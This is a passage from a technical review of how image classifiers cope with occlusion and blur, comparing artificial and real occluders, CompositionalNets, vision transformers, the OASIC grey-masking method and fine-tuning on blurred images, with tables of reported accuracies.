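CutMix helped ResNeXt-50 against artificial occluders. When Kassaw and colleagues pasted cut-out objects over more than half of the target, CutMix training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.5%. When they used boxes with a zebra print, it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4%. Those tests resemble CutMix training. The benefit did not carry over to the real occluders in the same study, so the large gains on black squares may be weak evidence of how well a model will recognise a dog behind a sofa. They did not test Cutout.

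### Artificial occluders as a substitute for real ones

Most research on occlusion relies on artificial occluders because they are easy to make and their size is known exactly. Kassaw and colleagues tested whether they produce the same results as real ones by placing white boxes, black boxes, random noise, zebra print or cut-out objects over unoccluded test images. They then ranked the 14 models separately on each type and on the real occluders.

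A Friedman test put the probability of random rankings agreeing at least this closely below one in 100 million. The team takes this as support for using artificial occluders to rank models.

However, doing better than random orderings is weak evidence that artificial occluders can replace real ones, because the test can give that result even if the five artificial rankings agree with one another better than with the real one. The plain vision transformer, ViT-B, came eighth on objects up to half hidden by real occluders but last on all five artificial types. Swin-B and DeiT-B took the top six places almost regardless of the occluder, so large differences between networks seem to persist when artificial occluders replace real ones, but small differences, such as the effect of an augmentation, may not.

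Accuracy figures from artificial occluders don't carry over to real ones. With more than half of the object hidden, Swin-B with Mixup scored 59.7% on real occluders and between 73.1% and 79.3% on artificial ones. The occluders may not be the only reason for the gap, because the artificial tests started from crops of unoccluded objects, which could be sharper and larger.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit when they added a memory component to AlexNet, meant to restore the complete object's features. It raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind uniform masks, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on objects behind pasted objects. They suggest that a uniform mask mainly suppresses some of the network's features, while a pasted object also activates misleading ones.

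### Fences, leaves and other scattered occluders

Kassaw and colleagues separately tested diffuse occluders, which cover an object in many small patches, as fences and leaves do. They measured diffuseness as the share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluded. The occluders were computer-drawn grids and slanted lines, with solid grey boxes for comparison. Five new participants labelled 50 images each.

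At high levels of coverage, Swin-B classified objects behind solid boxes nearly as well as people did, but it did clearly worse than people when the objects were behind grids and lines. The reported difference was about 9 percent when between 70% and 90% of the object was covered, which is larger than the gap between Swin-B and people in the main study.

In another experiment, they covered a quarter, half or three quarters of the image with evenly spaced squares of 1 to 16 pixels. Squares of up to 4 pixels hurt Swin-B more than they hurt people. With 16-pixel squares, there was little difference.

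The likely explanation is that Swin-B cuts its input into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide hides half of the image, every patch contains eight visible and eight hidden pixels, so the occluder distorts all of them. If the squares are 8 pixels wide and line up with the patches, half of the patches are untouched and the model can rely on those. In maps of which patches ViT-B uses, the visible parts of the object stood out behind large squares but much less behind small ones, which fits this explanation. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) likewise reports larger losses from scattered occluders than from connected ones.

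Training can help with real foliage, at least when it is thin. In *The Problem of Fragmented Occlusion in Object Detection*, Pegoraro and Pflugfelder (2020) trained an object detector on new data with fragmented occlusion, the kind foliage causes. The detector improved clearly on images where this occlusion was slight.

For dense foliage, using several frames of a video is more promising. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers, 2026) describes a method that shifts the frames so that the moving object stays in one place, then averages them. This makes the object clearer and blurs the leaves. The method looks for the shift that maximises the contrast of the average, because contrast is highest when the copies of the object line up.

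In the simulation with about 90% of the object covered, 84% of its pixels were visible in at least one frame of the sequence. Giving the averaged image to a standard classifier cut its error rate by 68% at that density. A classifier that sees only one frame therefore faces data uncertainty, but a second source of data can remove much of it. Movement between frames reveals parts of the object, whereas movement within a single exposure smears them.

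### CompositionalNets: separate models of parts and occluders

The most direct way to handle occlusion is to design the classifier to account for possible occluders. Kortylewski and colleagues did this with CompositionalNets, which keep VGG-16's feature-extraction layers and replace its final classification step.

1. The convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position.
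2. The network compares every vector with a set of typical patterns, which it found by grouping similar vectors from the training images. Many patterns correspond to recognisable parts, such as a tyre.
3. For each class and each of four typical viewpoints, an object model states which patterns to expect at which position. A car seen from the side should have tyres at the lower left and lower right.
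4. Five occluder models, learned from random pictures without any of the target objects, state which patterns are common anywhere in natural images.
5. At each position the network uses whichever explanation fits better, the object or an occluder. The class with the highest total wins.

In logarithms, the total for a class is

$$s = \sum_p \max(\log E_p, \log O_p)$$

where $E_p$ is how well the object model explains the features at position $p$, and $O_p$ is how well the best occluder model does.

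For example, a car might have four parts, one of them behind a bush. The car model scores −1 for each visible part and −9 for the hidden one, for a total of −12. The bus model fits all four positions moderately badly, scoring −2.5 at each, which totals −10. Without an occluder model, the network would classify the image as a bus. If an occluder model scores −3 everywhere, the hidden part scores −3 instead of −9. The car's total rises to −6 while the bus's stays at −10, so the network classifies the image as a car. Comparing the object and occluder scores at each position also shows where the occluder is, even though the training images had only class labels.

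Kortylewski and colleagues tested this on photographs of vehicles behind real occluders:

| Network and training images | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unoccluded | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| VGG-16, with Cutout | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, with pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet, unoccluded | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
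| CompositionalNet, with pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

At the heaviest occlusion level, a CompositionalNet trained without any occluded vehicles did better than a VGG-16 trained with them. That level has only 73 test images, but the advantage is consistent across the other levels.

On IRUO the order reversed, and CompositionalNet came last. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that their dataset is much more complex, with more varied classes and scenes, and that such designs may depend on having few classes and familiar types of occluder. CompositionalNet was 8 points behind VGG-16 even on unoccluded images, so much of the problem lies in ordinary recognition. One plausible cause is that its object models represent parts at fixed positions. Four viewpoints may be enough for a bus, but a cat's parts shift relative to each other when it curls up, stretches or climbs.

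Knowing what an occluder looks like seems to help people discount its features. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) briefly showed participants a single object, then a picture of one object partly covering another. Participants named the hidden object correctly 76.5% of the time when the single object had been the occluder, and 72.5% when it had been unrelated. Only 41 of 182 participants passed the quality checks, so the sample was rather selective.

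The team found the same effect in recurrent networks, which process an image in several passes. These networks usually recognised the hidden object better if they had to name the occluder first. But a sufficiently deep single-pass network did nearly as well as the best recurrent one, so this mechanism isn't the only way to perform well.

People also recognise an object much better behind a visible occluder than when the same regions are deleted, according to *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*. A visible occluder explains why a part is missing, whereas a gap is evidence that the object lacks that part. Tests that blank out pixels may therefore underestimate how well people handle real occlusion.

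### Does training on occluded images help with real occluders?

Kassaw and colleagues left occluded images out of training because, they write, earlier work had suggested that including them brings no benefit. They cite Kortylewski and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, but neither paper supports this well. Kortylewski and colleagues found that, with 60–80% of a vehicle hidden, training with Cutout raised the accuracy of VGG-16 by 12 points and training with pasted occluders raised it by 18. They call the effect limited because the network remained far less accurate than on whole vehicles, but the training did help. Zhu and colleagues did not test such training, but argued that no training set could include all the ways an object can be covered.

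In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) ran a small test with real occluders. They trained a detection network, YOLO, to find ten grocery items partly obscured by other items, shadows or poor lighting. It reached 51.1% precision after training on unoccluded images, 70.3% after training on occluded ones and 79.2% after training on both. The comparison is loose because the combined set was also larger and the test images may have differed between experiments, but the 28-point gain suggests that occluded training images help. Nobody has yet run this test on IRUO with a model as strong as Swin-B.

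### Using the scene around the object

King and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the surroundings can make up for an object's hidden parts. IRUO crops out most of the surroundings, so its human accuracy of 80% estimates how well people can identify an object from its visible parts and a narrow margin around them. People may do better with the whole photograph.

One of their two methods first identifies the scene, such as a cupboard, a counter or a refrigerator. It then multiplies the detector's score for each object by how often that object occurs in that scene:

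$$\text{score}(o) = P(o \mid \text{box}) \cdot P(o \mid \text{scene})$$

Suppose the detector gives a half-hidden can in the refrigerator a score of 0.5 for tomato soup and 0.4 for soy milk. In the dataset, tomato soup made up 0% of the objects in the refrigerator and canned soy milk 20%. Multiplying each score by these shares gives 0 and 0.08, so the answer changes to soy milk. If someone puts tomato soup in the refrigerator, this method can never recognise it.

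The other method trains a separate detector for each type of scene. When the training images were occluded, it raised precision on the groceries from 70.3% to 85.5%, while multiplying by scene frequencies raised it only to 71.0%. Multiplying helped more when the detector had seen only unoccluded images, raising precision from 51.1% to 57.4%.

Both methods depend on objects being in their usual places. On photographs of litter, separate detectors raised precision from 29.7% to 37.9%, but scene frequencies lowered it slightly, to 28.6%. Plastic bags made up 25% of the litter on pavements, 32% in vegetation and 30% on sand, so knowing the scene barely helps to identify the object. The groceries, by contrast, all came from a single home, and another household might store them differently.

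### Vision-language models and people

Newer comparisons mostly test vision-language models, and on harder questions than naming an object. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 such models on whether an object was occluded, how much of it was hidden and what the complete object would look like. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 62.2%, against 89.6% for people, a figure based on three volunteers. When the models had to choose the right description of the complete object, their average accuracy fell from 57.3% with less than 20% hidden to 36.8% with at least 40% hidden. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

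Pu, Sun and colleagues report a larger gap in *GestaltBench* (November 2026). People recognised 66.4% of the targets, and the best of 11 vision-language models recognised 29.7%. The images are perceptual puzzles, such as words concealed in scenery and animals drawn with typed characters. Only one of the 12 types hides part of the target behind something. The team also removed images that people could not recognise, which favours people. These results suggest that models have trouble assembling a whole from fragments, but they don't measure how well a model names a partly hidden object, such as a dog behind a lamp post.

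Whether models or people do better can depend on the test conditions. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found that recent models match or exceed people under conditions that suit machines, but struggle with some everyday categories unless they are fine-tuned or given a task-specific set of labels. On IRUO, Swin-B had both advantages, since it had trained on thousands of unoccluded pictures from the same video collection and only had to choose among the 23 classes.

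## How the pattern and texture of an occluder matter

Two occluders that hide the same share of an object can lower a classifier's accuracy by very different amounts. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, studied two possible reasons, the pattern of the covered area and the texture that fills it. In 2025 they covered parts of pictures of military vehicles with plain grey in several patterns. In 2026 they filled areas of similar shape with foliage, smoke, rubble or plain grey.

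### Scattered specks and connected areas

The vehicle pictures came from 18 classes. The classifiers were versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that picks the class whose short text best fits an image. This lets it classify vehicles without any training pictures of them. The team laid five grey patterns over the pictures, including scattered snow-like specks, rain-like streaks, and a solid block, and increased coverage from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%.

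They summarised each model's results in one number, the normalised area under the curve (NAUC). It is the mean accuracy over all severities, $\bar a$, divided by the accuracy on clear images, $a_0$:

$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{\bar a}{a_0}$$

A model that classifies 80% of clear images correctly and averages 48% accuracy over all severities has a NAUC of 60%. No model can come close to 100%, because it can only guess when the whole image is covered.

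One model had a NAUC of 61.3% under specks and streaks and 78.9% under connected areas. Specks probably remove less information than a solid block, because the pixels around them stay visible, so lost information is unlikely to explain this gap. This suggests that much of the damage is due to model uncertainty.

Maps of the regions that influenced the prediction fit this reading. They stayed on a tank's main features under the solid block, but under scattered patterns they began failing to separate the vehicle from the background at only 20% coverage.

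The type of network also mattered. A transformer version of CLIP had a NAUC of 60.0% under specks, while a convolutional version with the same accuracy on clear images had 38.2%. The team attributes the gap to the convolutional network building its first features from small neighbourhoods, nearly all of which contain specks. The convolutional network combines distant regions only in its deeper layers, where the damage is hard to separate from the object. A transformer can compare all its patches from the first layer.

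### Relative and absolute accuracy

NAUC is the mean accuracy over all severities divided by clean accuracy. The division allows comparison between models of different quality, but it can make an improvement look like a loss. The team adapted one CLIP transformer to the vehicles in two ways, by training only a new final layer and by fine-tuning every layer. Multiplying each model's NAUC by its clean accuracy recovers the mean accuracy, shown here for specks and for the solid block.

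| Training on vehicles | Clear images | NAUC, specks | Mean accuracy, specks | NAUC, block | Mean accuracy, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% | 76.0% | 42% |
| New final layer | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% | 73.9% | 62% |
| All layers | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% | 75.4% | 70% |

The new final layer made the model much less robust to specks as measured by NAUC, but mean accuracy under specks did not change, and accuracy on clear images rose by 28 points. The adapted model was more accurate than the unadapted one at low severities but less accurate at higher ones. With specks covering 30% of the image, it scored 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the unadapted model. Whether the new layer is an improvement therefore depends on how much snow will appear in the camera's images.

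NAUC is misleading for the fully fine-tuned model. It ranks this model below the unadapted one under specks, even though the fine-tuned model was at least as accurate at every severity. The team suggests that robustness to occlusion arises mainly in the early and middle layers, so a new final layer cannot recover details that earlier layers have discarded.

Better general training also helped. PE-Core, a newer CLIP-type model of similar size, was 25.5 points more accurate on clear images than the model in the table, and its average NAUC across the five patterns was 6.7 points higher. Its absolute accuracy under occlusion must therefore have been higher too. The team credits better data and stronger augmentation, although PE-Core also took larger images as input.

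### Why transformers tolerate missing patches

In an early test of transformers under occlusion, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, 2021) cut each ImageNet picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turned a random selection black. With half of the squares black, DeiT-S, a small transformer, classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50, which is about the same size, classified 0.1% correctly. With 90% of the squares black, the larger DeiT-B still scored 37%.

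Naseer and colleagues tested both networks with the same black squares. This makes their comparison cleaner than the one by Jain and colleagues, who deleted patches for the transformer but blacked them out for ResNet-50.

The difference probably lies in how each network combines regions. In every layer, a transformer replaces the information $v_i$ at patch $i$ with a weighted average over all patches:

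$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

The network scores how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$ from the contents of both, and softmax turns these scores into the weights $w_{ij}$. Suppose two visible patches each score 3 and two black ones each score 0. Each visible patch then gets a weight of about 0.48 and each black one about 0.02, so the black patches together get less than 5% of the total weight. A convolutional filter has a fixed weight for each position, so it gives a black square the same weight as the dog's leg that the square replaced.

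Naseer and colleagues averaged the attention weights of DeiT-B over the ImageNet test pictures and found that the early layers drew on all regions, while the deeper layers drew mostly on the visible ones. DeiT-B's final summary of a picture also changed little when parts were hidden. With half of the squares black, its correlation with the summary of the complete picture was 0.77, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50.

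They also ran a test that removes no part of the object. They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 image, so that two thirds of the input was black. DeiT-S classified about 63% correctly and ResNet-50 about 5%. The small pictures held enough information for much higher accuracy than ResNet-50 achieved, so its failure was almost entirely due to model uncertainty.

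This tolerance has limits. When the black squares were much larger, the gap between the two kinds of network narrowed considerably, probably because large squares can remove every clue to the class. Tolerance also depends on training, since a transformer may not give an unfamiliar patch a low score. The DeiT models were trained with extensive augmentation, and a larger transformer trained without it lost noticeably more accuracy when the squares did not line up with its patches.

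Newer convolutional networks have caught up with transformers in handling occlusion. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew horizontal lines over about a quarter of each of 80 objects. The lines were either black or a colour that blended in with the object or the background. Transformers were far more robust to the blended lines than ResNet, but so was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. Attention is therefore not the only way to tolerate missing regions. Older convolutional networks did much worse with black lines than with blended ones, while the colour made little difference to transformers and ConvNeXt.

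### The same shapes with different textures

The vehicle tests used plain grey, which has no texture, so they could not show what a real bush adds to the damage. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt tested this on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car. They used a program to generate smooth, cloud-like shapes that covered a chosen share of the picture, then filled the shapes with plain grey or with foliage, smoke or rubble cut from photographs. They built their classifier on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and fine-tuned it on unoccluded cars.

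At a given severity, all fillings hide the same amount, so differences in accuracy come from the occluder's appearance. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or plain grey did.

Gijzen's 2025 master's thesis, also titled *OASIC*, reports results for the same test on 29 types of tank. It uses the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 100% coverage, which is roughly the mean accuracy over all severities. Unlike NAUC, this area is not divided by clean accuracy. The last column shows a score for how much the regions that influenced the prediction overlapped with the occluder.

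| Filling | Mean accuracy | Overlap with the occluder |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 36.5% | 37.5 |
| Smoke | 28.0% | 41.4 |
| Foliage | 25.9% | 47.5 |
| Rubble | 23.9% | 47.2 |

The drop was 12.6 points larger with rubble than with grey. The overlap scores show that under foliage and rubble, the prediction depended more on the occluder and less on the visible parts of the tank, which may explain the difference. The test set had only 41 pictures, so small differences between rows mean little, but the ranking of grey and smoke above foliage and rubble matches the larger test on cars.

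The 12.6 points may understate the distraction, because plain grey is not neutral either. Jain and colleagues covered regions of pictures in eight plain colours to find out which regions ResNet-50 relied on. The results for different colours agreed hardly better than random results would.

### How OASIC removes the distraction

Removing an occluder's texture cannot bring back the hidden parts, but it can stop the texture from misleading the classifier. OASIC does this in six steps:

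1. **Store clear examples.** DINOv2 turns each patch of one clear picture per class into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The method keeps these vectors in a memory bank $M$.
2. **Map the anomalies.** For each patch $p$ of a new picture, the method computes the distance to the most similar stored patch:

$$d(p) = \min_{r \in M}\left(1 - \frac{p \cdot r}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}\right)$$

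The distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Scaling and smoothing the distances gives every pixel an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

3. **Set a threshold.** Otsu's method, a standard technique, looks for the threshold that best separates low scores from high ones.
4. **Mask in grey.** The method replaces all pixels above the threshold with the same mid-grey.
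5. **Estimate the severity.** The estimate is the average anomaly score of the picture.
6. **Choose a classifier.** The team fine-tuned a separate classifier for each upper limit of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100%, using pictures with grey areas that covered anything from nothing to that limit. The method picks the classifier whose limit is closest to the estimated severity.

The first two steps come from *AnomalyDINO*, which introduced a training-free way to find irregular regions in images, with a focus on industrial uses. For the threshold, Otsu's method maximises

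$$\omega_0\,\omega_1\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average scores. Suppose 60% of the pixels score 0.2 and 40% score 0.7. A threshold between the two groups gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5², or 0.06. A split that leaves half of the high-scoring pixels in the lower group gives only about 0.02.

The grey in step 4 matches the grey in the training pictures, so whatever covers the car, the classifier receives an occluder it has trained on. Kortylewski and colleagues had suspected that occluders vary too much in shape and appearance to simulate. Grey masking removes the variation in appearance, and the random training shapes cover some of the variation in shape.

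The map is most reliable when little of the picture is hidden. With foliage covering 20% of a car picture, a random covered pixel scored higher than a random visible one about 96% of the time. At 80% coverage, the figure was 67% for foliage and 58% for rubble. Guessing would give 50%.

### How much comes from training on occluded images

On the cars, *OASIC* raised the area under the accuracy curve by 23.7 points over fine-tuning on clear images and by 18.5 points over standard training on images occluded by foliage. Subtracting one gain from the other implies that standard training on foliage improved on fine-tuning with clear images by only 5.2 points. The paper presents its classification results as curves and differences, and its table of results covers only how well the method locates occluders.

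The tank experiments in the thesis allow a check, because they include the scores themselves.

| Method | Mean accuracy over all severities | Highest accuracy at any severity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 25.9% | 70.2% |
| Trained on foliage | 36.2% | 63.3% |
| Grey masking, one classifier | 41.8% | 68.1% |
| Grey masking, classifier chosen by severity | 42.6% | 76.1% |

Training on foliage gained 10.3 points on the tanks, well over half of the full method's 16.7, but supplied about a fifth of the total gain on the cars. The 5.2 points are therefore a poor guide to what occlusion training can achieve in general.

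The averages also combine foliage with smoke and rubble, which the foliage-trained model had never seen. In a separate comparison, *OASIC* gives the results for each occluder, with every occlusion-trained model prepared for the severity of the test:

| Tested on | Trained on clear images | Trained on foliage | Grey training and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 25.9% | 39.2% | 39.5% |
| Smoke | 28.0% | 35.5% | 43.7% |
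| Rubble | 23.9% | 34.0% | 39.2% |

When designers know the occluder will be foliage, ordinary training on foliage works as well as grey masking. Masking works better when the occluder is unknown. Even then, the foliage-trained model scored 7 to 10 points higher on smoke and rubble than the model trained on unoccluded tanks. This supports the survey's claim that a network can learn occluded samples, and shows that part of what it learns carries over to new textures.

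### Matching the training to the severity

Choosing a classifier by severity added only 0.8 points to the mean accuracy on tanks, far less than the margin of error of about 4 points. Its clearest benefit was on lightly covered pictures. Above 40% coverage, a single classifier trained on all coverage levels from 0 to 90% did almost as well as choosing by severity.

A poor match between training and test can nevertheless be very costly. Gijzen tested each classifier on tanks behind plain grey at every severity, with these accuracies:

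| Share covered in training | Tested on clear images | Tested at 40% | Tested at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | 50.1% | 9.7% |
| Exactly 20% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 13.8% |
| Exactly 80% | 19.0% | 27.7% | 40.7% |
| Anything from 0 to 80% | 65.9% | 57.5% | 39.7% |

Training on images with 20% of the tank covered hardly helped when 80% was covered. Gunasekaran and Jaiman had found that training with a small occluder gave most of the benefit of training with a large one, but they covered at most a third of the car, and their finding does not hold under heavier occlusion. A model trained only on heavily covered tanks could barely classify a fully visible one.

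Training on a wide range of severities avoids both failures, but scores about 5 points lower on clear images. It also removes the need for an exact estimate of severity. The average anomaly score overestimated severity for lightly covered images and underestimated it for heavily covered ones, but selecting among classifiers trained on ranges worked almost as well with this estimate as with a nearly exact one.

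### What the method must know in advance

OASIC needs clear reference pictures of the objects and classifiers already trained on grey-covered pictures. For the tanks, one reference picture per class was enough, and adding as many as nine more did not improve the anomaly maps.

The anomaly map can be used without knowing what the occluder is. Gijzen compared it with OVSeg, a model that locates whatever a text prompt names. With the prompt "vegetation", OVSeg located foliage reasonably well but did no better than chance on smoke, while the anomaly map worked on both. But when foliage covered 80% of the picture, OVSeg with the right prompt located it better than the anomaly map did, so knowing the occluder can still help in the hardest cases.

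The method assumes that anything unlike the reference patches is an occluder. A car parked in front of another car would probably not be masked, because its doors and wheels resemble those in the reference patches. An unusual paint job could be greyed out by mistake. Otsu's method divides the pixels into two groups even when the object is fully visible, so it can mask parts of the object, which slightly lowered accuracy on unoccluded tanks. Gijzen also notes that the severity estimate covers the whole picture, so a bush beside the tank raises the estimate without hiding any of the tank.

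Grey masking also works only if part of the object is intact. When motion blur affects every patch of a moving object, masking all the unusual patches would remove the whole object, so a classifier has to learn from the blurred pixels.

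## Training on blurred images

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tested whether a network can learn motion blur from examples, which neither the survey nor the paper it cites did. They blurred ImageNet photographs in several ways, trained a network on some of the blurred images, and measured how much of the lost accuracy the network recovered.

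### How they made the blur

Their classifier was VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. Most ImageNet pictures are sharp, because people tend to upload their best shots. The team resized each test picture so that its shorter side measured 384 pixels, then convolved it with one of three main kinds of blur kernel:

- Discs with a radius of 2, 4, 6 or 8 pixels imitate a lens that is out of focus.
- Straight lines, one pixel wide and 4 or 8 pixels long, imitate an object that moves at constant speed.
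- Curved paths imitate the shake of a hand-held camera.

To make a shake kernel, a program chose six control points on a grid of 15 by 15 pixels and joined them with a smooth curve. It varied the intensity along the curve, much as a real camera records more light at positions where it stays longer. It then centred the curve in an array of 17 by 17 pixels and scaled the weights to sum to 1.

The team made 10,000 shake kernels for training and 100 others for testing. No test kernel appeared in training, so the network could not succeed by memorising the test paths. But both sets came from the same program with the same settings, so good results on shake show only that the network can handle new paths of a familiar kind. The straight kernels are a harder test for a network trained on shake because they are generated in a different way.

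The blur was moderate. The network received most pictures reduced to 256 pixels, which shortened the 8-pixel line to about 5 pixels and the shake path to at most 11. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, criticise the kernels as a limited set of fixed length. Their own simulated camera paths fill arrays of 128 by 128 pixels. Vasiljevic and colleagues also blurred each picture uniformly, whereas real blur often varies across the image.

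### Accuracy before training on blur

The study measures top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable. VGG-16 scored 90.9% on sharp pictures, 83.3% under horizontal motion of 8 pixels, 69.0% under camera shake and 61.0% under the heaviest defocus. ResNet, a newer network, lost about as much under the heaviest defocus, falling from 92.9% to 66.1%.

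One comparison suggests that lost information was not the main cause. VGG-16's accuracy on sharp pictures was practically the same at 256 and 512 pixels, but on heavily defocused pictures it fell from 61.0% at 256 pixels to 22.5% when the same pictures were enlarged to 512. Enlarging a picture removes no information, but it spreads the blur over twice as many pixels in each direction, which makes the picture look less like anything in the training set.

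### Accuracy after training on blur

Vasiljevic and colleagues then fine-tuned VGG-16 for three epochs, or passes through the training pictures. They trained several versions, each on a different mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. In the version trained on camera shake, 20% of the pictures were sharp.

| Tested on | Original network | Trained on sharp and four strengths of defocus | Trained on heavy defocus only | Trained on sharp and camera shake |
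|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures | 90.9% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Heavy defocus | 61.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

(All figures are top-5 accuracy at 256 pixels.)

The original network had lost 21.9 points to camera shake. Training on shaken pictures recovered 19.8 of them but lost 0.3 points on sharp pictures. The test pictures were the same before and after this training, so missing information can explain at most about 2 of the 21.9 points. The rest was model uncertainty, because the original network had not been trained on pictures that looked like these.

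The network trained only on heavy defocus shows the effect of unfamiliarity most clearly. It classified 88.4% of heavily defocused pictures correctly but only 16.1% of sharp ones. Lost information cannot explain any of this failure, because a sharp picture contains all the information needed to compute its blurred version. The tank classifier trained only on heavily covered vehicles failed similarly on fully visible ones.

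These results count against the stronger reading of the survey's claim, at least for blur of this strength. A network can learn simulated motion blur from examples about as well as other networks learned erased squares. On ImageNet, training with Cutout left an accuracy gap of about 7 points between whole and partly covered pictures. That gap is hard to compare with the blur result, because Chun and colleagues counted only the most probable class.

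### Why training on one blur can fail on another

Training on one kind of blur helped with some other kinds and slightly harmed another. The shake-trained network recovered 21 of the 30 points lost to heavy defocus, although its fine-tuning included no defocused pictures. Training on defocus recovered 12 of the 22 points lost to shake. But networks trained on any mixture of sharp and defocused pictures scored about 81% on horizontal motion, below the original network's 83.3%.

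Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the blur. A defocus disc weakens fine detail equally in every direction, while horizontal motion weakens it in only one. Training on sharp and defocused pictures therefore gives a network no examples of fine detail weakened in a single direction.

Shake probably worked better as training data because its paths curve and change direction. Paths that wander widely resemble a disc, and those that run nearly straight resemble the horizontal line. Training on shake raised accuracy on horizontal motion from 83.3% to 88.5%, recovering about two thirds of what the original network had lost. This is better evidence of general learning than the result on shake, because the straight kernels were not part of the training recipe.

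Training at one defocus strength also transfers unevenly to others. Training on sharp pictures and moderate defocus (a radius of 4 pixels) raised accuracy under heavy defocus only from 61.0% to 66.9%. Training on sharp pictures and heavy defocus raised accuracy under moderate defocus from 81.5% to 85.4%, while training directly on moderate defocus raised it to 89.8%. Designers who know that pictures will be out of focus, but not by how much, therefore do better to train on a range of strengths. The same held for occlusion once more than about a third of the object was covered.

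Knowing the exact blur in advance added little. On heavy defocus, the network trained only on that blur beat the one trained on a mixture by 1.4 points, but it did far worse on everything else. Sayed and Brostow found a larger benefit from specialisation in object detection, where the model must also draw a box around each object. They trained separate networks for different categories of camera motion and used another module to estimate which network to apply.

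Motion blur can make the training labels for object detection wrong. A moving dog smears beyond the box that an annotator drew around it in the sharp picture, so the box no longer fits. Correcting the boxes helped more than any other remedy tested. Classification doesn't have this problem, because blur doesn't change the object's class.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with Gaussian blur, which spreads light evenly in all directions. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 blurred ImageNet pictures and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Training on the strongest blur gave the best results, raising top-5 accuracy on strongly blurred pictures from 86.0% to 92.9%, and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most probable class, from 64.9% to 75.3%. Accuracy on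 sharp pictures hardly changed.

Training this transformer on blur did not help it with noise, nor did plain fine-tuning on noise help it with blur. Chun and colleagues had found the same pattern in convolutional networks. Other methods can improve robustness to motion blur without blurred training images.

### Tasks that need finer detail

Under ImageNet's top-5 measure, a network is correct if any of its five guesses is right. It can therefore succeed on a blurred dog by listing five similar breeds, so the 2-point gap that remains after training on shake may understate how much useful detail was lost. The remaining gap is larger on harder tasks.

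Vasiljevic and colleagues tested one such task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They scored it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the total area the two regions cover. Heavy defocus lowered the score from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. Fine-tuning recovered about 42% of the loss, compared with 87% in classification under the same blur. It also lowered the segmentation score on sharp pictures by 1.8 points.

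They suggest that blur affects this task more fundamentally because it smears light across the borders the network has to find. Within four pixels of a border, the score was 55.5% on sharp pictures and 30.5% on heavily defocused ones after fine-tuning. The smaller training set may have contributed to the gap, so data uncertainty may not explain all of it.

As with occlusion, human performance can show whether the remaining errors are avoidable. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds and gave the same task to three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They blurred the pictures at five strengths and also tested added noise. Each person saw the most distorted version of a picture first, so nobody could recognise it from having already seen a clearer one.

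People and networks did about equally well on clear pictures, but people did much better than networks on blurred ones. Fine-tuning on blurred pictures improved the networks without closing the gap, so some of their remaining error came from model uncertainty.

However, Dodge and Karam trained their networks on only 25 pictures per breed, or 250 in all, while Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set. Training on more blurred dog pictures might have closed much of the gap. The dog pictures also had Gaussian blur, and people may have more trouble with motion blur, which can swap light and dark bands.

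### What changes inside the network

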